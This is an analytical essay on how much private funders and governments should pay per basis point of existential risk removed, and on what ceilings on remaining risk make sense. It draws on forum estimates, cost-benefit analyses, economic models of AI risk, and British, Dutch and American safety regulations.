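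NunoSempere compares this with buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would pay that much if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500.

For a funder, the mistake can be expensive. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Cost | Reduction | Price per basis point |
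|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 5 basis points | $4 million |
| B | $40 million | 4 basis points | $10 million |
| C | $40 million | 1 basis point | $40 million |
| D | $50 million | 0.5 basis points | $100 million |

The foundation should fund A, B and C, which together remove ten basis points. Its threshold should be $40 million per basis point, the price of the last plan it can afford. If it used the global health price of $4 billion per basis point instead, all four plans would easily qualify. It might then fund C and D because they applied first, and remove only 1.5 basis points for $90 million.

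All this assumes that the foundation is limited by money. If it has plenty of money but too few people who can run good projects, it can set a higher minimum reduction.

### A lower and an upper figure

Nobody has a complete list of plans with reliable prices, so NunoSempere works out bounds from very general assumptions.

For the lower figure, he imagines that everyone who funds work on existential risk spends all their money and brings the risk to zero. He estimates the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk over roughly the next hundred years at 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. Dividing the money by the risk gives a mean of about $5.4 million per basis point and a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million.

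He calls this a minimum willingness to pay. If plans at this price could remove the whole risk, funders could afford to buy them all, so it would be strange to refuse one. In practice, the cheap plans will run out long before the whole risk is removed. Funders will then have money left and should be willing to pay more.

The figure depends on how much money is available. In 2021, people discussing the same question thought the effective altruism movement might have $50 billion. Dividing that by a risk of one in six gives $30 million per basis point, more than five times the later figure. Anyone using the method should enter current funds instead of copying the $5.4 million.

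For the upper figure, he imagines the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organise against a threat such as a pandemic or dangerous AI. It employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. Multiplying the geometric means of these three ranges gives a total of about $32 trillion. The risk falls by 10,000 basis points, so each basis point costs about $3 billion, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

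If a plan costs more than this, even an effort on that scale couldn't afford to solve the problem at that price. NunoSempere treats that as a sign of gross inefficiency or of a Pascal's mugging. He concedes that a limit on what humanity can spend doesn't logically limit what a small donor should pay, since the donor may value the future much more than most people do.

The assumption that the effort removes a 100% risk matters more than he suggests. If the same $32 trillion removed a 15% risk, which is a more natural starting point for most people in the field, each basis point would cost about $21 billion. A limit of $3 billion per basis point therefore seems too low for automatic rejection, though a cost above it is a good reason to ask hard questions.

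The bounds leave a wide gap. The proposers of a plan that costs $2 million per basis point should expect enthusiastic funding if the estimate survives checking, while those of a plan that costs $50 billion per basis point should expect every private funder to refuse. A plan at $100 million per basis point costs about twenty times the lower bound and a thirtieth of the upper bound, so neither bound settles whether to fund it. Funders will probably compare it with whatever else the money could buy.

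### AI safety research as a benchmark

NunoSempere tries to narrow the gap by looking for an existing kind of work that could absorb more money without becoming much less effective. GiveWell does something similar when it compares global health charities with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

He considers the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, but decides against it because its results vary too much from year to year, its returns diminish fairly steeply, and it spends only about an hour on each grant. He chooses technical AI safety research instead, with a training programme called MATS as his example.

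His estimate starts from the achievements of the whole field so far:

- The field has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points.
- It contains 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in the field for 3 to 7 years on average.

Multiplying the number of people by the annual cost per person and the number of years gives the total spending. Dividing that by the reduction in risk gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. A funder who uses this benchmark would reject a plan that cost more per basis point and fund more safety research instead.

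The benchmark is hard to use because its high end is about 700 times its low end, and nearly all of that gap comes from guesses about how much the field has achieved and how many people work in it. SoGive noted that the reduction might be larger than assumed, the field smaller, the careers much shorter and the people more expensive. The first three would make the research cheaper per basis point.

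The work may also have made things worse. NunoSempere notes that people worried about AI were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the success of those companies attracted less scrupulous imitators. His estimate counts only the benefits. He argues that technical research is relatively harmless, and that AI already gets so much attention that safety research can hardly attract much more.

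His results also show that averaging prices can mislead. The median price for AI safety research is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, because the price is extremely high in the few cases where the field achieved almost nothing. If a $10 million plan is equally likely to remove one basis point or a hundredth of one, its price per basis point is either $10 million or $1 billion, which averages $505 million. But the expected reduction is 0.505 basis points, so the funder is paying about $20 million for each expected basis point. The figure to compare with the bar is therefore the plan's cost divided by its expected reduction. For AI safety research, that is about $7 million per basis point.

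### Earlier answers

In 2021, Zhang was comfortable funding robust plans at about $100 million per basis point, and leaned towards paying $300 million if a grant was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding a plan immediately but thought it deserved research and seed money. He was against funding plans at far above $10 billion.

He got the $100 million by working backwards from a project he declined to name, which people in the field had recently come to think was worth funding. He then adjusted for his own optimism and for money that might arrive later. In September 2022 he added a warning that the numbers were off the cuff and that he saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He also worried that other people would build on them.

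NunoSempere mentions unpublished estimates by Thomas Kwa that derive their prices from Zhang's. In 2022, SoGive collected answers from Zhang's discussion and similar ones, took the median of about $1 billion, and converted it to £750 million as a tentative standard for recommending charities. Because these figures are not independent, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

SoGive had also tried to calculate a price from its global health standard of £5,000 per life. If only people alive today count, reducing existential risk by a basis point is worth £4 billion. If the future is as large as the most generous estimates allow, it is worth £2.5 × 10⁵⁵, far more than all the money in the world, which is probably less than £10¹⁴. SoGive doubted that either figure would help identify the best charities, so it used the median instead.

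A reader asked why SoGive needed a threshold at all, since a funder choosing between plans for reducing existential risk can start with the most cost-effective and continue until the money runs out. This works for a funder who can see all the plans at once, but most grantmakers see them one at a time and need some way to decide whether to spend now or wait. The reader suggested funding a top percentage of the first year's applications and using their cost-effectiveness to set the next year's threshold, which seems much better than polling a forum.

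The $20 billion per basis point figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a January 2021 podcast interview, which Eevee (2021) shared in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she put the cost of the work she had studied at $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion.

Cotra's estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which her colleagues had studied because it looked robust and could absorb a great deal of money. She called the estimate conservative and thought that work on AI was more cost-effective. The estimate was not meant as a threshold for choosing between existential risk plans. If reducing the risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation, the estimate comes to $25,000 per life. That is five times what the best global health charities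 spend to save a life, so the case for spending it depends on the value of future generations.

The default settings of a Rethink Priorities model describe an $8 billion to $20 billion programme that reduces existential risk by 0.6%. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but if the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it equals 60 basis points, and the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The defaults are only meant to illustrate how the model works.

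| Source of the figure | Price per basis point | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, lower | $5.4 million | All the field's money divided by all the risk |
| NunoSempere, AI safety | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | Cost of an existing kind of work |
| Rethink Priorities | $133 million–$333 million | Illustration, recalculated |
| Zhang | $100 million–$1 billion | Guess at what good plans cost |
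| SoGive | £750 million | Median of forum answers |
| NunoSempere, upper | $3 billion | Largest plausible world effort |
| Khorton, a forum member | $3.5 billion | Value of saving people alive today |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Conservative estimate for pathogen research |
| NunoSempere, in 2021 | Over $70 billion | Global health prices |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Zhang counted any permanent loss of more than half of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while NunoSempere considered only extinction, for simplicity. It also isn't always clear whether people meant the risk this century or over all time. Even so, most of the gap between the figures at the bottom and top of the table comes from the difference between what a reduction is worth and what it costs.

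### What a government should pay

A government can raise taxes if a plan is worth more to its citizens than the money, so it needs to know what survival is worth to them. The standard tool is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each accept a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, in return for $1,000 more pay. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

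Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from wages in dangerous jobs, purchases such as smoke alarms and bike helmets, or surveys that ask people how much they would pay to lower their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

With a round figure of $10 million, a plan that lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.1% is worth $10,000 to each American. For 330 million people, that makes:

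$10 million × 330 million × 0.1% = $3.3 trillion

This is $330 billion per basis point, before counting foreigners or future generations. MacAskill did a similar calculation in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), and put the total at over $1 trillion. He doesn't expect governments to spend that much. He takes the number as evidence of a hidden demand for safety, which he thinks will emerge as the dangers become more obvious.

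In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the tool to an actual list of policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which includes many disasters that humanity would survive. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a risk of 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. On these figures, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

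Their list includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. The rest of the argument is short:

1. The policies lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so the policies save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
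3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces that to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even with these cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. Using that figure, the main official value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

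At $400 billion for ten basis points, the package costs $40 billion per basis point, about thirteen times the figure above which NunoSempere would definitely not fund a plan. A government could still reasonably buy it, because its citizens would otherwise spend the money on things worth less to them. A foundation with $100 million should spend it on something cheaper per basis point.

The high price is also slightly misleading, because it attributes the plan's whole cost to preventing the worst catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic policies on the list cost about $30 billion a year, over 90% of the list's total. If they cut the risk that much, they pay for themselves, and the protection against a global catastrophe comes at no extra cost.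 A government should therefore subtract a plan's ordinary benefits from its cost before calculating the price per basis point.

The argument has a serious gap at step 1, where the reduction of 0.1 percentage points rests on a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claim that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be. But with the cautious inputs, the package needs a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points to break even, so it would not be worth its cost if the true effect were half of what they assume.

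Some parts of the package may not be worth their cost even if the whole package is. Returns diminish as a government funds more items, and the wastewater network costs over $120 billion, compared with $10 billion for AI safety. A government should test each item separately, given the others it has already funded.

The method also justifies almost no spending on refuges, which are shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge might greatly reduce existential risk while saving hardly any of the people who paid for it. Shulman and Thornley propose adding to the calculation what citizens would pay out of concern for future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

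In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should not go beyond cost-benefit analysis and use a calculation like Bostrom's, which counts potential future lives, because voters would reject the sacrifices it could justify. They argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much, because the policies that reduce it most cheaply already pass a cost-benefit test. That seems plausible while governments spend so little on reducing the risk, but it depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgment that the remaining policies would add little.

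### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should spend in total. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The probability of extinction is:

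δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which he sets at 1%.
- φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, which he sets at half.
- x is each person's spending and N is the number of people.
- α is the effectiveness of the spending. He sets it so that a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable risk.

Spending is at its best level when giving up another dollar of consumption would harm a person as much as the extra safety would benefit them. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

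With these inputs, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of national income every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then runs the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level averages 8.1% of income a year across these runs and is at least 1% in about 65% of them. It is zero in about 33%, mostly because the risk is very low or the spending doesn't work well. In the book chapter *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) repeats the claim that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases.

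The working paper seems to have a mistake in its units. National income is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Nobody should want to pay that much, since the cost is about four times the benefit. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to treat the whole decade's income as one unit, so ten years of spending counts as one.

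Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this, and in the model it has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best spending for a 1% risk is then zero, the figure Jones reports for a 0.1% risk. For a 5% risk, it is 8.3% of income a year, his figure for a 0.5% risk.

Jones's conclusion may still be right, but it requires a higher risk than he assumes. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates can justify very large spending if his guesses about effectiveness are right, but a 1% risk can't unless the money works better than he assumes or future generations count. He gives no direct evidence for his effectiveness figures, which matter as much as the risk.

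### Does the value of a statistical life extend to extinction?

One objection is that people's stated values barely respond to the size of a small risk. Suppose someone says they would pay $500 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, and $300 to avoid a one in a million chance. The first answer implies that the value of a statistical life is $5 million, and the second implies $300 million. Answers like these could therefore support almost any value for a reduction of 10⁻⁸. Wilkinson's example of the jurors and the fingerprint evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to questions about money.

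This is a good reason not to ask people what they would pay for a reduction of 10⁻⁸. It is a weaker objection to the official American figures, which come mainly from studies of wages. Those studies usually concern risks of about one in 10,000, and the package that Shulman and Thornley describe lowers each American's risk by about five in 10,000 over a decade, so they aren't extrapolating very far.

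For much smaller reductions, it makes sense to keep the value per life constant and scale the total value down in proportion to the reduction. Otherwise, a government could change a programme's value by splitting it into 10,000 pieces.

Scaling up the value of a statistical life to a whole population is more dangerous. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, which is 33 times the world's annual output and more than anyone could pay. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and it no longer applies once the payment takes a large share of someone's income.

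In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, Christopher Clay doubted that the figure reflects public opinion at all. He suspected it has more to do with governments avoiding blame, since they spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that a government would pay much more to save a few hostages, and probably neglects cheap ways of saving other lives. He concluded that officials designed the figure for small trade-offs and that it makes no sense when applied to extinction.

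They are right that governments don't follow the number consistently, but the same is true in road safety, where the number is still useful for showing which policies waste money. From one person's point of view, a one in 10,000 chance of dying is the same risk of death whether or not everyone else would die too. Cost-benefit analysis can count that person's potential loss without claiming to measure everything bad about extinction.

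The value of a statistical life may not capture everything people would pay to prevent a catastrophe. People who pay for a safer car expect their children to outlive them, and might pay more to prevent a disaster that would kill their children too. American and British officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered plague. On the other hand, the Americans who ranked issues for Coleman and colleagues put extinction risk low on the list. The value of a statistical life is best treated as a rough estimate of what it is worth to prevent the deaths of people alive today, with any value for future generations counted separately.

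A private funder's target should state the maximum price the funder will pay per basis point of risk removed, along with the budget and the date, because the right price depends on both. At $40 million per basis point, for example, a $2 million grant has to remove at least a twentieth of a basis point, which the applicant can work out before applying. To set the maximum, the funder can rank plans from lowest to highest price per basis point and use the price of the last one the budget covers. If every plan costs more per basis point than the funder expects to pay in future, it can save the money for later. A government's target should instead require that the value of the lives saved, plus any ordinary benefits, exceeds the cost.

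## Setting a ceiling on the risk that remains

A plan that lowers existential risk this century from 20% to 19% removes 100 basis points. At $40 million per basis point, a funder should be willing to pay $4 billion for it. But the plan leaves far more risk than any ordinary safety rule allows. If the remaining 19% is all extinction risk, spread evenly over the century, each person on Earth has about a 1 in 475 chance of dying from it each year. In Britain, an industry may normally impose a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year on a member of the public.

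A risk ceiling is a level of remaining risk above which people judge a plan or activity unacceptable. Because the ceiling limits only the final level of risk, a plan can raise the risk and still pass. For example, an experiment that raises the yearly risk of extinction from one in ten million to one in two million stays under a ceiling of one in a million.

Whether a ceiling makes sense depends on what its user controls. A company that wants to run a dangerous experiment can bring the experiment's risk to zero by not running it, and a regulator can refuse permission, so a ceiling suits both. A foundation with $10 million can't bring the world's risk from 20% down to 1%. If it required that, it would reject every application, including one that removed 100 basis points. It needs a minimum reduction or a price instead. Governments need both kinds of rule, because they license some dangers and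 can only reduce others.

### Britain's limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It distinguishes rules based on equity, which give everyone a right to some level of protection, from rules based on utility, which compare the costs and benefits of each safety measure. A price per basis point is a utility rule. HSE's complaint about utility rules is that they put no upper bound on risk, so its own framework combines the two:

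- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons.
- A yearly risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".
- A risk in between is tolerable if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

HSE admits that the upper limits rarely constrain companies. In 1999/2000, the risk of death for construction workers was 1 in 21,438, well below the limit. ALARP therefore matters more in practice. It requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

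HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, explains how this could work for chemical plants. It values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose a new valve would prevent a tenth of a death in expectation, which is worth £165,000. If the plant's risk is near the bottom of the tolerable range, the company might have to pay up to £165,000 for the valve. Near the top, it might have to pay ten times that, the highest multiple anyone had suggested. Above the limit, it must act almost regardless of cost.

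This differs from a funding bar, which puts the same price on a basis point whatever the starting risk. Only fairness to the people who bear the most risk can justify paying more near the limit.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often use F/N curves, which plot the highest tolerable frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE regards an accident with at least 50 deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from industrial sites to be just tolerable. The chemical plant guidance extends the curve with a slope of −1, so the highest tolerable frequency falls to a tenth when the number of deaths is ten times higher.

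The Dutch nuclear limit is stricter for large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives it as 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The last row of the table extends both rules far beyond their intended use.

| Deaths in one accident | HSE's limit, extended with a slope of −1 | Dutch nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
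| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

With a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant. The Dutch rule instead treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. This extra weight is disputed, and the HSE guidance mentions research that questioned it and prefers expected deaths as the measure. Regulators also disagree on the numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

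### American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from a reactor with risks people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* gives a similar goal for fatal cancer, at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission has insisted that these are goals, not limits.

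The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh (2025), describes where such numbers come from. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators approved reactors without directly addressing "how safe is safe enough?" In 1980, an advisory committee proposed a trial upper limit and lower goal for each risk. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt hours, so it proposed a limit of 10 cancer deaths for nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two. The committee also proposed giving large accidents slightly more weight by applying a coefficient of 1.2 to early deaths. Used as an exponent, that makes an accident with 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000.

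A ceiling set relative to other existential risks rises when those risks rise. Suppose a new technology may add at most 0.1% of the existential risk from all other sources. If the risk from those sources is 10% this century, the ceiling is one basis point. If an arms race raises that risk to 30%, the ceiling triples, although this is a worse time to add danger. Natural risk is a steadier baseline. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century would give a ceiling of one in ten million.

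### When everyone could die

HSE's limit on the risk to an individual member of the public would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. Its limit for large accidents, extended to eight billion deaths, would allow a 1 in 800 billion chance each year. These limits differ by a factor of 80 million, so anyone applying an "ordinary safety standard" to extinction has to specify which one.

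The individual limit is a poor fit for humanity as a whole. HSE considers a risk of one in a million a year very low because it adds only a ten-thousandth to people's existing risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Humanity has no equivalent of death from old age, and Ord estimates its natural risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a million a year. Adding only a ten-thousandth to that risk would mean a limit of one in ten billion a year.

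The difference matters a great deal if future people count. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives humanity a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, while a risk of 1 in 10 billion a year gives it a 90% chance of lasting another billion years.

The fairness argument also changes when the risk is extinction. A chemical plant puts its neighbours at risk for the benefit of its owners and customers, but extinction would kill the owners too. Everyone alive today is equally exposed, even if some benefit more than others. The clearest unfairness is to future people, who would lose the chance to live. HSE lists the fear of irreversible harm to future generations among the concerns that have no agreed weight.

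Nobody can show that a new technology's chance of causing extinction is as low as one in ten billion, so in practice a ceiling that strict forbids anything that could credibly cause extinction. HSE accepts that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood", which has the same effect.

### Thresholds for advanced AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI ask whether companies that develop advanced AI should have risk ceilings like those in other industries. They call these ceilings "risk thresholds" and define them by the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company might promise that its system will add no more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a stated amount of damage. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, that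 requires additional safeguards once a system has it.

Their case for risk thresholds has several parts:

- The threshold concerns the harm itself. A dangerous-sounding capability may do little damage if no criminals have access to it.
- A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly.
- If a company sets the number in advance, it can't decide after seeing an estimate that the risk was acceptable all along. It is also more likely to act on the estimate.
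- Regulators can set the permitted risk and leave companies to find the cheapest way of meeting it, so the rules don't lock in early safety methods.

The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which understand their systems, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. General-purpose technology has many effects, so somebody must decide which ones the developer is responsible for. And people disagree about how to value lives, future generations and scientific progress. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these value judgments implicitly whenever they release a system. That is a good reply to the objection about values, but it doesn't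 make the risk estimates more reliable.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose the ceiling on the added risk of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Analysts estimate that ten groups will attempt an attack in a year, and that a system with a certain level of biological knowledge would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk is about 1 in 100 a year, ten times the ceiling. That level of knowledge becomes a capability threshold, and a system that reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least nine-tenths of the added risk. Staff can then test the system's knowledge, which is much easier than estimating the risk again for every release.

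Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This is sensible, but it gives up much of a threshold's protection against motivated reasoning, because a company that may overrule the threshold can still talk itself into a release.

When the paper came out in June 2024, numerical ceilings on AI risk hardly existed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies with capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI's "risk thresholds" were actually levels of capability. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define intolerable risks, but the wording let them use capabilities instead of probabilities. Regulators had set numerical thresholds for the computation used to train a system, at 10²⁵ operations in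 the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US executive order. Those thresholds identify systems that deserve a closer look but don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

### Proposed ceilings on extinction risk

The strictest proposed ceiling is zero. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum essay, argues that anyone who accepts a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept it again, and that repeated risks make extinction nearly certain. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because people will use the same reasoning to postpone stopping again. The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. It makes exceptions for steps that lower total extinction risk or prevent a fate worse than extinction.

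The argument works if the risks stay about the same size. If they shrink quickly enough, they never add up to certainty. For example, a risk of 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on forever adds up to less than 2%. A fixed budget for all future risks would therefore also avoid near-certain extinction, though keeping to it takes more discipline than refusing outright. A commenter made the related objection that successful AI might bring lasting safety and end the series of gambles. If someone could show that this is true, it would be an excellent reason to take one gamble.

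Another proposal came up in an online debate about pausing AI, before GPT-5 was released. One participant was willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, because AI might cure ageing and reduce other existential risks. They guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk and would have accepted releasing it and then pausing. A reader found the figure wild, since it means 800,000 deaths in expectation. Someone else replied that any decision affecting all of civilisation involves harms and benefits on that scale. This is true, but the ceiling then depends entirely on the estimated benefits, which are at least as speculative as the risk.

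A forum survey of engineering safety standards lists a target for American bridges of about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life, and a limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It also includes the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable. The author concludes that the tolerable risk of extinction should be considerably lower than that of a skyscraper collapsing, because extinction would kill everyone and leave no second chance. The comparison makes a 10% risk of extinction look reckless, but it doesn't set a specific ceiling. It also depends on the author's view that no other looming threat requires superintelligence to stop it.

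### Jones's model of growth against risk

Economists would rather derive a ceiling from what people stand to gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% as an illustration. People should keep using AI as long as:

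value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. For an average American today, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000, so the left-hand side is about 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption means less to them. The left-hand side therefore rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

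How soon that happens depends on a number called γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
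| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5. That is already below 6, so people should never start, whichever value of γ they use.

Jones then considers a risk that people take once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and people may also live to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

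| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because the good that consumption can do anyone is limited. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer lives, and each extra year of life directly offsets a year that extinction would take away. In a simple version without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the years of life in the future, so a 50% chance of losing them all breaks even.

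Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the ceiling, depending on what AI does for people. If AI only makes them richer, then with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the ceiling from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the ceiling from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too.

The 90% figure compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it doesn't justify running a 90% risk of extinction. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Using his inputs for the case with γ at 2, infinite consumption, longer lives and the original discount rate, the cutoff is 30.4%. If the risk today is 20%, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting ten years is better still if the delay lowers the risk to below about 17%. HSE's approach accounts for this by requiring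 that a risk below the limit still be as low as reasonably practicable.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Treating it as worse would lower all his cutoffs.

### Steps that lower the total risk

A strict ceiling can forbid something that makes humanity safer. Suppose other dangers carry a 10% risk this century, and a new technology would halve that risk while adding a 1% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 6%, but the technology's own risk would exceed a ceiling of one basis point.

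The ceiling could instead apply to the net change in risk, but developers could then claim many kinds of benefits to offset the danger they create. Commenters on the forum essay raised the best-known example, that a company may believe somebody else will build the same AI if it holds back. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its rivals' expected systems in the baseline, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

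An offset should count only if the evidence for it is as good as the evidence for the added risk. It should also be measured against the best realistic alternative, which may be an agreement among rivals. In the example, if a slower version of the technology would halve the other dangers while adding only 0.1%, the developer can't justify adding 1%.

### Many actors below the ceiling

Suppose a ceiling allows each new AI model to carry an extinction risk of up to 1 in 10,000. Five companies that each release ten models a year could together create a risk of about 0.5% a year and nearly 5% over a decade, even if every release stayed within the ceiling.

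American rocket regulators dealt with a smaller version of this. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed hardly changed, but it can't grow when somebody divides the danger into more categories.

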